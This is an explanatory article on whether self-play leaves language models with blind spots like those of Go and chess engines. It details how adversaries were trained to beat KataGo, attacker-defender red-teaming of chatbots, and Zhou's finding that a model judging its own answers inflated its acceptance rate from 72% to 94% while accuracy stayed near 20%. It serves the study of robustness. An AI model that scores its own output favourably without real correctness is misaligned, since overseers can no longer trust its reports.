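# Do language models trained by self-play inherit the blind spots of Go and chess engines?

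## Self-play, blind spots and what carrying over would mean

Self-play trains an AI system on experience that the system generates itself. In a board game, the program plays against a copy of itself or an earlier version, and learns from the results. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the term by those two kinds of opponent. For language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, the term has broadened to cover any training in which a model's opponents, partners or problems come from the model itself or from models that train alongside it.

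Self-play has produced Go and chess programs that no human can match, but it has left some of them with an odd weakness. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far above the level of professionals. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an opponent that beats KataGo in more than 97% of games, even though it loses to amateurs. Language models are now trained in similar loops. Whether they pick up the same kind of weakness depends on what kind of weakness it is. It has to be defined in terms that apply beyond Go, because losing a game to a strange opponent has no direct equivalent in what a chatbot does.

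### How self-play works

The Go program KataGo combines a neural network with a search program. Given a board position, the network produces a list of plausible next moves and an estimate of who will win. The search plays out the promising moves and checks how good the resulting positions look. Together they play better than the network alone. KataGo then plays a great many games against itself with the search switched on, and training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search rated best and the side that eventually won. A better network improves the search, which produces better games for further training. David Wu, who wrote KataGo and named it after *kata*, the martial-arts forms that a student practises with no opponent, describes this loop in a Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*.

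A major attraction of self-play is that the opponent is always at the right level. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) points out that a human beginner would learn very little from playing only world champions. A program playing a copy of itself never has that problem.

A network trained by self-play learns only from games between copies of itself. If neither copy ever makes a certain move, the network never trains on the positions that follow, so its estimates of them go uncorrected. The copies also fail to exploit any weakness they share. Suppose the network wrongly rates a surrounded group of stones as secure. An opponent that judged the group correctly would capture it. In self-play, the copy that owns the group doesn't defend it, and the other copy plays elsewhere because it rates an attack as hopeless, so the result of the game doesn't reveal the mistake.

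Self-play removes many weaknesses. Training will already have exposed most exploits that are easy to discover, as Wang and colleagues note, so the remaining ones are those that a near-identical opponent tends not to find. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suspect that facing a single opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning discourages exploration. They reached this view by elimination, after replacing KataGo's type of network with a different one and finding that the attack still worked. They did not compare KataGo with an equally strong engine that had learned some other way, so self-play is a likely but unproven cause of the weakness in Go.

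### Why an even score against oneself means nothing

Take a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both sides have the same options. Go is not quite like this, because Black moves first, but playing every match twice with the colours swapped takes care of that, a device that *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) uses for turn-based games generally. Write s(a, b) for the average score of strategy a against strategy b, counting 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Swapping the players flips the sign:

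s(a, b) = −s(b, a)

The exploitability of a fixed strategy a is the most that any opponent can win against it:

E(a) = the maximum, over all opponents b, of s(b, a)

*Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines exploitability more generally, as the value of the game (what perfect play guarantees) minus the strategy's worst-case payoff. In a symmetric game, the value is zero and the two definitions agree. Exploitability is never negative in such a game, because an opponent can always copy the strategy and break even. It is zero only for a strategy that nobody can beat on average, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium strategy.

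Now let the opponent be a copy. The first equation becomes s(a, a) = −s(a, a), and the only number equal to its own negative is zero. Every strategy breaks even against itself, however good or bad it is. Rock-paper-scissors shows how little that tells anyone:

| Strategy | Score against its own copy | Best reply | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | Always paper | 1 |
| Rock half the time, paper and scissors a quarter each | 0 | Always paper | 0.25 |
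| One third each | 0 | Nothing does better than break even | 0 |

Beating one's earlier versions is not much better as evidence. A learner that starts with rock can discover paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but exploitability stays at 1 throughout. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) points out that self-play assumes an improvement against the latest opponent is also an improvement against all the earlier ones. This is roughly true in games where players can be ranked by skill, but not where strategies beat one another in a cycle.

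Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an unexploitable strategy, but those proofs do not cover a neural network that learns from a finite number of games, so they do not guarantee that it will be robust. Nobody can check a Go system's exploitability directly either, since the game has around 10^172 possible states. Researchers can instead train an adversary, a program whose only purpose is to beat one particular system, the victim. The adversary's win rate gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

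A strong ordinary opponent is a poor substitute for one tailored to exploit a particular player. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) matched a near-perfect player of a small poker game against a weak learned player. The near-perfect player won only about 30% of what a tailor-made opponent could have won, even though the weak player was slightly more exploitable than one that acted at random. However, exploitability doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. A strong chess player with a single losing line and a player who always resigns both get the maximum score. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also considering how much training an adversary needs to find the exploit.

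### Coverage

Exploitability measures how badly a strategy can lose. When a strong system is exploitable, the reason often has to do with coverage, which is the share of possible situations that appear in training often enough for the system to learn them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a situation arises only after five particular choices, and that each choice independently comes up 1% of the time in self-play. The probability that a game contains the situation is 0.01^5, or 10^−10, so the expected number of appearances in a hundred million games (10^8) is 0.01. The situation would never appear in about 99 out of 100 training runs of that length. But if an opponent makes all five choices and wants the situation to happen, it happens in every game.

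The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each choice had a 10% probability, the same hundred million games would contain about a thousand examples. Starting one game in a thousand from the situation itself would give a hundred thousand.

KataGo's developers tried something like the latter on problem 120 from a 1713 Go collection, a famous problem with unusual shapes that essentially every program had failed to solve. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a week of extra self-play in which about 70% of games began from positions in the problem. The developers gave the program no correct moves or evaluations. After the extra training, it handled the problem well and proposed new moves along the best line known to humans. Evidently the system could learn this material but hadn't trained on it enough. However, this was one informal run, and it improved play on that problem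 without showing a general cure for blind spots.

Rarity can't fully explain the blind spots either. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues took simulated robots that had learned contests such as sumo wrestling by self-play and matched them against opponents that flailed at random or did nothing, behavior very unlike what the robots had trained for. These opponents won less than 1% of the time in sumo and in a game where a runner has to get past a blocker, but 30% to 50% of the time in some penalty shootouts. Most unfamiliar situations, then, do little harm. Failures occur when a rule that works in ordinary cases gives the wrong answer in a rare one. Wu explains KataGo's blind spot this way. Groups of stones that loop back on themselves are very rare in training, so the network extrapolates incorrectly from ordinary groups. People usually pick up the idea after a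 few examples.

A blind spot here means a family of situations in which a generally strong system fails systematically, although weaker players or ordinary people can handle them. This definition excludes isolated blunders and problems that are simply hard.

### Self-play without a board

Self-play on language models takes several forms. The closest to Go is a game with a winner. *SPADE* (2026) lists one among the early examples, a word game called Adversarial Taboo in which whatever a model gains in one role it loses in the other. In these games, the opponents' moves also determine what text the learner sees in training. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) warns that opponents of uneven skill can fill training with some strategies and leave others out.

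A model can also write its own problems. A challenger poses them, a solver answers them, and a verifier (unit tests, a fixed rule or another model) checks whether the answers are right. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), one model is both challenger and solver.

Safety training uses an attacker, which writes prompts meant to draw out bad behaviour, and a defender, which learns to resist them. One model plays both roles in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025). *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a dedicated attacker whose precursors have helped train every production model since GPT-5.2.

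In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a judge, whose verdict is the reward. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), this is meant to make the judge's work easier, because each model must point out the other's flaws.

Where there is an opponent, exploitability still makes sense, even if attacker and defender have different jobs and no symmetry forces their score to be even. A defender's record against its own attacker is a record against one opponent. A model that writes and solves mathematics problems needs a different yardstick. Let S(m, D) be the share of problems from source D that model m answers correctly. Then define

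gap(m) = S(m, own problems) − the minimum, over a fixed list of outside sources D, of S(m, D)

The outside source on which the model scores worst plays the same role as the best opponent in a game. A hypothetical model that scores 90% on its own problems, 85% on textbook exercises and 40% on shopping sums has a gap of 50 points, and averaging the outside sources would hide much of that. For the measure to be valid, a reliable outside check has to mark the answers, and the sources have to be of comparable difficulty by some standard other than the model's own results, such as how well people do on them. Otherwise, a page of research mathematics would give every model an enormous gap.

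There is some reason to expect gaps in the questions that models write for themselves. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, had current models write a thousand queries at a time and measured their variety with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct kinds in a collection. Without examples to start from, DeepSeek-V4 reached 12.0 and GPT-5.5 reached 11.1. A reference pool of only 175 tasks was more varied, at 20.0, and prompting with the whole pool raised the score of the generated queries to 29.1. The experiment tested finished models at a single point, so it does not show that variety shrinks over rounds of training. It also does not show that the models would get the missing kinds of question wrong.

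### Three tests and a control

One test is whether a model's score rises on self-made data while it stalls or falls on outside data. The self-made part may be the questions or the marking. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen3 model answer grade-school mathematics questions, judge its own answers without seeing the solutions, and train towards the ones it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its true accuracy stayed at about 20%. As in the Go example, the weakness is shared, because the judge accepts the errors that the solver makes. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low with an answer format that suppressed the model's reasoning. When the model was allowed to reason, the gap between its acceptance rate and its true accuracy shrank to roughly 9 to 13 percentage points. A smaller gap is expected when accuracy is higher, because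 even a judge that accepts everything can overstate accuracy only by the share of answers that are wrong.

One test for a blind spot is whether there is a simple family of inputs that people handle and the model does not. Tseng and colleagues offer a careful version of this test. A system is not "human-robust" if an all-knowing observer could hand some of its decisions to a person of ordinary skill who, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. The better result must be intentional because a beginner can stumble into the right move for a bad reason. The standard also depends on who the person is, so a claim about a language model has to state whether it means a layperson or, say, a working programmer.

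One test is whether **a fresh adversary** trained against the frozen model finds failures that return after patching. Freezing the model makes this an ordinary learning problem, because the opponent no longer adapts. In the runner-and-blocker game, Gleave and colleagues trained a blocker that never stood up and still won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal blocker, using less than 3% of the victim's training. When the runner could not see this blocker, the runner won 99% of the time, so the blocker had been winning through what the runner saw and not by getting in the way. Further training protected the runner against that adversary, but repeating the attack produced a new one that beat it by different means. An adversary that needed as much training as its victim would prove little, because any player can win half its games against a copy of itself. The adversary should also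 be weak against other opponents, or it may simply be the better player.

As a control, all three tests need the same base model (the language model before self-play) trained without self-play. Language models have faults before self-play begins, so an adversary that finds a fault hasn't shown that self-play caused it. Ideally the control gets a similar amount of training on outside material, then faces the same questions, the same simple inputs and an adversary with the same budget. Zhou ran a narrower comparison, keeping the algorithm and data but rewarding answers that matched the true solution. The inflated pass rate disappeared and accuracy rose by three points, which identifies self-judging as the cause of the problem. The comparison doesn't show what learning from self-made answers does by itself, because the model learned from them in both cases.

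If the control fails as often as the self-trained model, the fault came from something other than self-play. If it fails less often, self-play is the likely source. If it fails more often, self-play has reduced the fault, which researchers would miss if they attacked only the self-trained model.

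## Go and chess engines: the cyclic attack on KataGo and related failures

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of the same colour connected along the lines form a group. The empty points beside a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling the last of them. Strong play depends on judging early which groups will survive. KataGo does this better than any human in ordinary positions, but it misjudges cyclic groups, which loop around and connect to themselves. Such a group can be so large that losing it loses the game.

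### Training an opponent for one network

Wang and colleagues did not know about this weakness when they started. They froze KataGo's strongest network of the time and had a second network, the adversary, play against it repeatedly. The adversary started from random weights and trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run the frozen network on any position but did not use its weights.

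A random player would lose every game to KataGo at full strength and learn very slowly, so the researchers first trained the adversary against early versions of KataGo. Each time it won often enough, they matched it against a later version, and eventually against versions that searched more deeply.

The first exploit this produced was partly a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo had trained under computer rules that give a player no points for an area still containing enemy stones, even hopeless ones. The adversary left stones in KataGo's territory, KataGo passed too early, and the adversary then passed and won on points. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%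 after its last move, but KataGo won 1.2% of the games.

The researchers then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The adversary lost its next 1,000 games. They repeated the procedure against the patched program, and this time the adversary learned the cyclic attack. Learning it took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo, far more than learning the passing trick had taken.

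### How the attack unfolds

In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed in detail, the adversary's opening moves were so poor that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began building a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group was dead, meaning it could not avoid eventual capture. KataGo's stones spread around it and took control of the centre.

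From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounded the KataGo stones that were surrounding its own. KataGo's stones linked up into a ring, with the adversary's small group inside and a growing wall outside. For more than a hundred moves, KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found, but it played elsewhere. At move 189 the adversary made escape impossible, and KataGo lost a game it had been winning by a huge margin.

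KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of such a game, then reverses its estimate shortly before the capture, often only one move before. A human can defend easily, because the group inside the ring has few liberties and can be captured before the ring runs out of its own.

A further experiment shows that the loop itself causes the misjudgement. Wang and colleagues built pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, with the loop complete in one and broken in the other. In one pair, the change did not affect the score, the liberties, the survival of any group or the best next moves, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

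### How often it works

Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Without search, KataGo lost all 1,000 games. At 4,096 visits, where Wang and colleagues estimate it is already much stronger than the best human players, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. The adversary won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million, where a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

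More search helps KataGo, but slowly. In ten decisive positions from games against an earlier version of the adversary, it chose a losing move every time with 1,600 visits, but found a winning move in eight of them with 500,000. The final adversary had trained against deeper search, and its traps took longer to play out. About 8.4 moves passed between KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture and the capture itself, compared with 6.4 for traps that had beaten a shallower search. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

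The adversary is a poor Go player, so it did not win through general strength. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. On a public server, it settled at around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank, after more than 2,300 games.

Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 games against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat these programs, and the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than those of the program it was playing.

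People transfer the idea much better. Kellin Pelrine, the researchers' Go expert, is the amateur whose win *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* describes. After studying the adversary's games, he won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the same server without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. The weakness closely fits the definition of a blind spot because ordinary players can both exploit it and defend against it. Yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited it before, though Go players had used KataGo heavily since 2019.

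### Repairs and new attacks

In December 2022 David Wu, KataGo's creator, set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. He spent hours adding contrasting examples by hand, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. Players later contributed other cyclic positions, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

The repair worked against the original adversary. By May 2023, that adversary won only 5.9% of games against KataGo without search, and none against KataGo with modest amounts of search. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different cyclic attack. The new version was also more specialised, and its win rate against the unrepaired KataGo fell from 97% to 56%.

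Tseng and colleagues continued this contest with networks from December 2023 and May 2024. Their results follow those of Wang and colleagues in the table.

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before repair | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original cyclic | No search | 6% |
| May 2023 | Original cyclic, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
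| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Second retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Second retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Gift | 512 | 0% |
| May 2024 | Second retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | Third retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Third retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |

The gift attack was new and does not involve a loop. It uses Go's "superko" rule, which forbids recreating an earlier board position. The adversary arranges the stones so that KataGo needlessly gives up two of its own. KataGo would normally be able to capture one stone in return, but here that would repeat an earlier position, so the rule forbids it, and an adversary group that had looked dead survives. In a sample game on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's estimated chance of winning had reached 98% by move 24, and little looked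 suspicious for the first hundred moves.

The network receives an input that marks moves that superko forbids, but Wu found that its raw outputs in these positions did not change when he changed the rule. His best guess is that the shape is harmless in almost every ordinary game, so the network has learned to treat it as harmless everywhere. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, which explains why extra search fixes it more easily than the cyclic mistake.

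In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from both of Tseng and colleagues' attacks to the training data. The May 2024 network resisted both attacks but was still vulnerable to the next cyclic adversary. The last stage of that adversary's training took 293 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), less than 1% of the roughly 41,500 used to train the network. The figure rises to 9% when all the earlier training the adversary built on is included.

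The 27% and 56% win rates at 65,536 visits come from different adversaries, so the rise does not mean that KataGo had become weaker. Both are below the 72% that the original attack achieved against the unrepaired network, even though that network used far more search, so the repairs had made the weakness harder to exploit.

Tseng and colleagues also tried a more systematic defence. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. In each defensive round, 18% of the games were against the adversary and the rest were ordinary self-play. After each round, KataGo could beat the adversary it had just trained against and the earlier ones with a little search. The final adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

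A separate adversary, trained without access to the intermediate versions, won 81% of games at 512 visits using less than 5% of the defended network's compute. At 4,096 visits it won 4%. The defence therefore gave KataGo substantial protection against that attack when it searched deeply, but did not make it immune to attacks in general. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make KataGo robust, if someone could generate them with less compute.

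All nine adversaries in that contest used cyclic groups, but they varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. KataGo had to learn to defend against these variations more or less separately, whereas a human player who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against the others.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

It is not known whether the attack works against KataGo's newest networks. Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger networks that the project began releasing in May 2024, because their attack software would have needed extra engineering to run them. The project's release notes from April 2025 up to KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) do not mention cyclic groups. This is weak evidence either way, because the notes mostly describe the software, not the positions used in training.

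One KataGo feature from October 2025 concerns blind spots in general. When a user steps through a line of play and the search finds a good move it had missed, the program can apply that finding to earlier positions. The feature is experimental and off by default. It also depends on a user leading the search to the right place, which nobody does during a game.

KataGo lost a publicised match in July 2026, but for other reasons. now Finance's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one. Shin had a two-stone head start and five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. The head start alone put Shin 18.5 points ahead at the beginning of the deciding game, with an estimated 99% chance of winning. The game was mainly a contest over territory, with no fierce fighting in the middle. The result is some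 evidence of the size of the gap between KataGo and the best human, but very little evidence about blind spots.

### Why KataGo misjudges loops

The simplest explanation for KataGo's weakness is that cyclic groups rarely arise in self-play. KataGo's developers start about 14% of its games from various unusual positions to fill such gaps, but few of these involve cyclic groups. Training KataGo on particular cyclic attacks made it resist them, which supports this explanation.

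Wu attributes the narrow coverage of each repair to both the rarity of cyclic fights and KataGo's weak generalisation. In Wu's account, cyclic fights vary enormously. The ring can be large or small, solid or loosely connected. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and either side may be racing to capture the other first. Ordinary fights between large groups vary just as much, but self-play produces plenty of them. What KataGo learns from ordinary fights does not carry over well enough to rings, so the few rings in its self-play games leave it untrained on many kinds. An adversary needs to find only one of these kinds, and then has little reason to look for others.

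Wu has also suggested that the network may estimate a group's safety by passing information along its stones and adding up liberties on the way. This works on a branching group because every branch ends, but on a ring the information returns to where it started. The network may then count the same liberties repeatedly, which would make the ring look extremely safe.

The post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* objects that KataGo can solve simpler survival problems where a group has inside liberties. Wu replied that this supports his view, since the network handles inside liberties until a large loop is present. The paired positions fit his reply. Wang and colleagues also found that completing a loop strongly changed a few parts of the network, and that training on cyclic positions changed the same parts. These findings show where in the network the error appears, but they did not trace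 the counting itself, so the double-counting account is still a hypothesis.

The type of network was another possible cause. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, which mostly combine information from neighbouring points and pass it across the board layer by layer. Such a network might well learn a local rule that fails on a large ring. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which divides the board into small patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other patch in each layer. They trained it from scratch through self-play, so it could not have picked up the mistake by copying KataGo.

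With 32,768 visits, the new program played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals. It was still vulnerable to the cyclic attack. The original adversary had never played against it, but won 2.5% of games when the program used 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games when the program used 65,536 visits, and a human expert could copy the attack.

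Including the training it inherited, the adversary had used more than four times as much compute as the transformer program, though its further training alone took less than the program's training did. The 2.5% result and the human replication are therefore better evidence of a shared blind spot than the 78% result.

The experiment rules out convolutional networks as a necessary cause, but a much deeper transformer or some other design might still avoid the problem. Tseng and colleagues doubt that slightly more depth would help, because their program also failed on 13×13 boards and misjudged a ring they had built on an 11×11 board, where information has a shorter distance to travel.

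They also trained a small convolutional program in a similar way and tracked both programs over time. Vulnerability to the original adversary appeared early and tended to grow as the programs became stronger, so more ordinary self-play was evidently not removing the weakness. However, because both programs learned by self-play, it is still a suspected but unproven cause.

### Chess engines

The best-known chess example is a set of puzzles called Penrose positions, after the physicist Roger Penrose. One side has many more pieces, but the board is blocked so that the extra pieces cannot achieve anything. People can see that the game should be a draw, but engines tend to predict a win for the side with more pieces. In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Tom Zahavy and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a version of AlphaZero, the company's self-play system for Go, chess and shogi, as a group of players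 with an incentive to play differently from one another. The group solved twice as many difficult puzzles as ordinary AlphaZero, including Penrose positions.

In both games, a program that plays far above human level misjudges a structure that people understand. The chess result also fits Tseng and colleagues' suspicion about practising against a single near-identical opponent. But that result comes from puzzles, and an opponent still has to steer a real game into such a position before the misjudgement can affect the result. Solving more puzzles does not show that a program is harder to exploit.

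The closest Go equivalent is a position that Wang and colleagues composed by hand. Black can win by following the simple rule of connecting any two of its groups that White threatens to separate. KataGo, playing Black against a copy of itself, loses 40% of the time, perhaps because Black must follow the rule for many moves without a mistake. Wang and colleagues consider composing such a position easier in many ways than finding an adversary, because KataGo might never let an opponent reach it. The cyclic attack is the more serious failure because it starts from an empty board and uses only legal moves. There is evidence that strong chess engines have blind spots, but it does not include a repeatable way to beat them.

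### Go as a favourable case

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go ought to be one of the easier places to build a robust system. KataGo's ordinary play is far beyond human ability, whereas language models at the time of their paper still struggled to surpass people on average in many areas. An attacker in Go can only choose among a limited set of legal moves, while someone attacking a language model can write almost anything. Go is also a contest, so resisting an opponent is part of playing well and doesn't require a trade-off with usefulness. The researchers also knew which attack to defend against, and a novice can learn the defence. They conclude that if robustness is this difficult in Go, it will probably be harder in more open-ended uses.

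This is a good argument against assuming that a more capable model will automatically be robust. It is weaker evidence that language models will have the same kind of blind spot. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. A single misjudged group can decide a whole game, while a single mistake in a conversation often does less damage. The main reason for doubt is that language models learn from a vast range of human writing before any self-play begins, so they may already be able to handle situations that their self-play never produces.

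## Language models that play games against themselves

The closest counterpart to KataGo's training is having a language model play a game against a copy of itself and learn from the result. Researchers usually do this hoping to improve the model's mathematics and general reasoning rather than its skill at the game, so they mostly report benchmark scores. There is much less evidence on how easily an opponent could exploit the trained model's play.

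### A word game with a secret target

An early example is Adversarial Taboo, in which an attacker who knows a secret word tries to make a defender say it without realising. The defender tries to work out the word and announce it, winning if the guess is right and losing if it is wrong. The game is a tie if nobody has won after five turns. A program can decide the winner by searching the text for the word.

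Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, trained two open models on this game. The models first imitated games played by GPT-4, because they could not reliably follow the rules. Over three rounds, each model then played a copy of itself, using secret words from a list of 50,000 common ones, and learned from the winning side's turns. The training also used two anchors, meaning outside data or a frozen model that keeps self-play near a chosen distribution. One was a penalty for drifting from the previous version of the model, and the other was ordinary instruction-following examples.

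The smaller model, LLaMA-2-7B, initially averaged 49.2 on eight benchmarks, then 50.2 after imitation and 52.6 after self-play. Ordinary fine-tuning in place of self-play brought the average to 51.2, so self-play added about 1.4 points more than fine-tuning did. Self-play on a guessing game about cities left the model slightly worse than imitation alone. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the game's narrow range of topics, which would be a coverage problem, but the game was also not adversarial, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

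They measured playing strength only against GPT-4 and the models' own checkpoints. They did not measure exploitability or train a model against a fixed opponent for comparison.

### How SPIRAL trains both players

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, used three games: tic-tac-toe, a three-card game called Kuhn poker, and a negotiation in which two players trade resources that they value differently. Training repeats the following steps:

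1. The system picks a game and gives the model a text description of the position and of its role.
2. The model writes out its reasoning and then a move. A program extracts the move and updates the game.
3. The same model replies in the other role, and the roles alternate until the game ends.
4. The winning role receives a reward of 1 and the losing role −1. A draw gives both 0.
5. Training makes the text from the more successful role more likely and the text from the less successful role less likely.

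One set of weights therefore plays both sides, and only the prompt tells the model which side it is on. This creates a difficulty when one role is easier than the other, as moving first is in tic-tac-toe. The system keeps a running average b of the reward R for each role in each game, and learns from the difference A:

b ← 0.95b + 0.05R

A = R − b

If the first player's running average reward is 0.4, subtracting it from each result makes a win count as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning within about 200 training steps, and its accuracy in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%. Unlike Cheng and colleagues, Liu and colleagues used no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

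### Results outside the games

The table shows average scores on eight mathematics and reasoning benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had received no instruction training.

| Training added to the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Kuhn poker against a fixed Mistral model | 29.6 |
| Kuhn poker against a fixed Gemini model | 33.4 |
| Kuhn poker by self-play | 43.4 |
| Imitation of 25,000 winning games by a larger model | 39.7 |
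| Self-play on all three games | 44.5 |
| RLVR on mathematics problems | 46.0 |

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores a model's answers by automatically checking them against known solutions. Training directly on mathematics was still slightly better than playing games, but adding game self-play after RLVR raised the average further, to 47.9.

These results are good evidence that self-play trained this model better than either fixed opponent did, but weaker evidence of a large general gain in reasoning. Self-play added only 2.0 points to an instruction-trained Llama model and 1.4 to a model already trained to reason. Much of the large gain on the untrained model may have come from practice at solving problems in steps, which other training also provides.

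Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, added a cooperative card game and compared their models with SPIRAL. They report better play than the baselines on the training games, and up to 28.7% improvement on more complex games that the models had not seen. When each model answered benchmark questions alone, their three-game model averaged 62.8 and SPIRAL 63.8, up from 60.7 before self-play. The difference is small, but the three-game model's better play evidently did not make it better than SPIRAL at reasoning.

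### Beating one opponent is not robustness

Liu and colleagues also compare win rates. The model trained against Gemini won none of its games against Gemini at first and 62.5% by step 384, which they interpret as exploiting a static opponent. The self-play model won between 50.9% and 52.3% of its games against its version from 16 steps earlier, which they interpret as continued learning. The benchmark scores support their preference for self-play, but these win rates do not, because almost any player that changes slowly will roughly break even against a recent copy of itself.

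Their tournament results show that testing against a single opponent can be misleading. The models played Pig Dice, a game of deciding when to stop rolling, which was not part of their training. The model trained only on negotiation won 98.6% of its games against Gemini-2.0-Flash, but only 1.1% against the models trained on tic-tac-toe and poker.

These players are also far from superhuman. After training on all three games, the model won about 54% of its tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker games against Gemini-2.0-Flash, and 33% of its negotiation games. If an adversary beat such a model, the most likely explanation would be weak play overall rather than a blind spot.

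Yuan and colleagues tested competitive play against opponents that used tree search or equilibrium strategies. Such opponents can miss a large weakness in the player being tested, as the near-perfect player did in the poker match that Timbers and colleagues set up.

### Measuring exploitability exactly

Kuhn poker is small enough that a strategy's exploitability can be measured exactly. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and receives a card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player can check or bet one more chip. After a check, the second player can check, which ends the hand, or bet. A player facing a bet can fold or call, and the higher card wins if nobody folds. When both players play perfectly, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, as *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement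 Learning* (2026) notes.

A player can face only 12 distinct decisions across the two seats, each defined by the player's card and the betting so far. To measure a language model, a researcher would present each decision many times and record how often the model chose each action. The researcher could then calculate the best response to the model. At each decision, the opponent works out which cards the model could hold, given how it has acted, and picks the action with the highest average payoff.

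Suppose a timid player bets only with a king and calls only with a king. The results, in chips per hand for the timid player, are:

| Timid player's seat | Against its own copy | Against the best response | Perfect play by both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −1/3 | −1/18 |
| Second | 0 | −1/6 | +1/18 |

When the timid player moves second, the best response is to play the same way but also bet with a jack, a bluff that makes the timid player fold its queen. When the timid player moves first, a check reveals that it does not have the king, so the opponent can bet with any card and win the pot. Averaged over both seats, the timid player's exploitability is a quarter of a chip per hand, though it breaks even against itself.

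No published study appears to have measured exploitability in a language model trained by self-play. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes how to calculate it exactly over Kuhn poker's 12 decisions, but for simple test opponents. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports exploitability in Kuhn poker and two larger games, but the players are programs that language models wrote. SPIRAL used Kuhn poker for training and could have measured exploitability there with little extra computing.

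The published figures are weak evidence that the model was still losing games through mistakes when it played second. Over training, the first player's share of wins in self-play rose from 43% to 62%, even though perfect players always draw at tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker slightly favours the second player. The figures are not broken down by game, so the first player's advantage could instead come from the negotiation game, if that game strongly favours whoever moves first.

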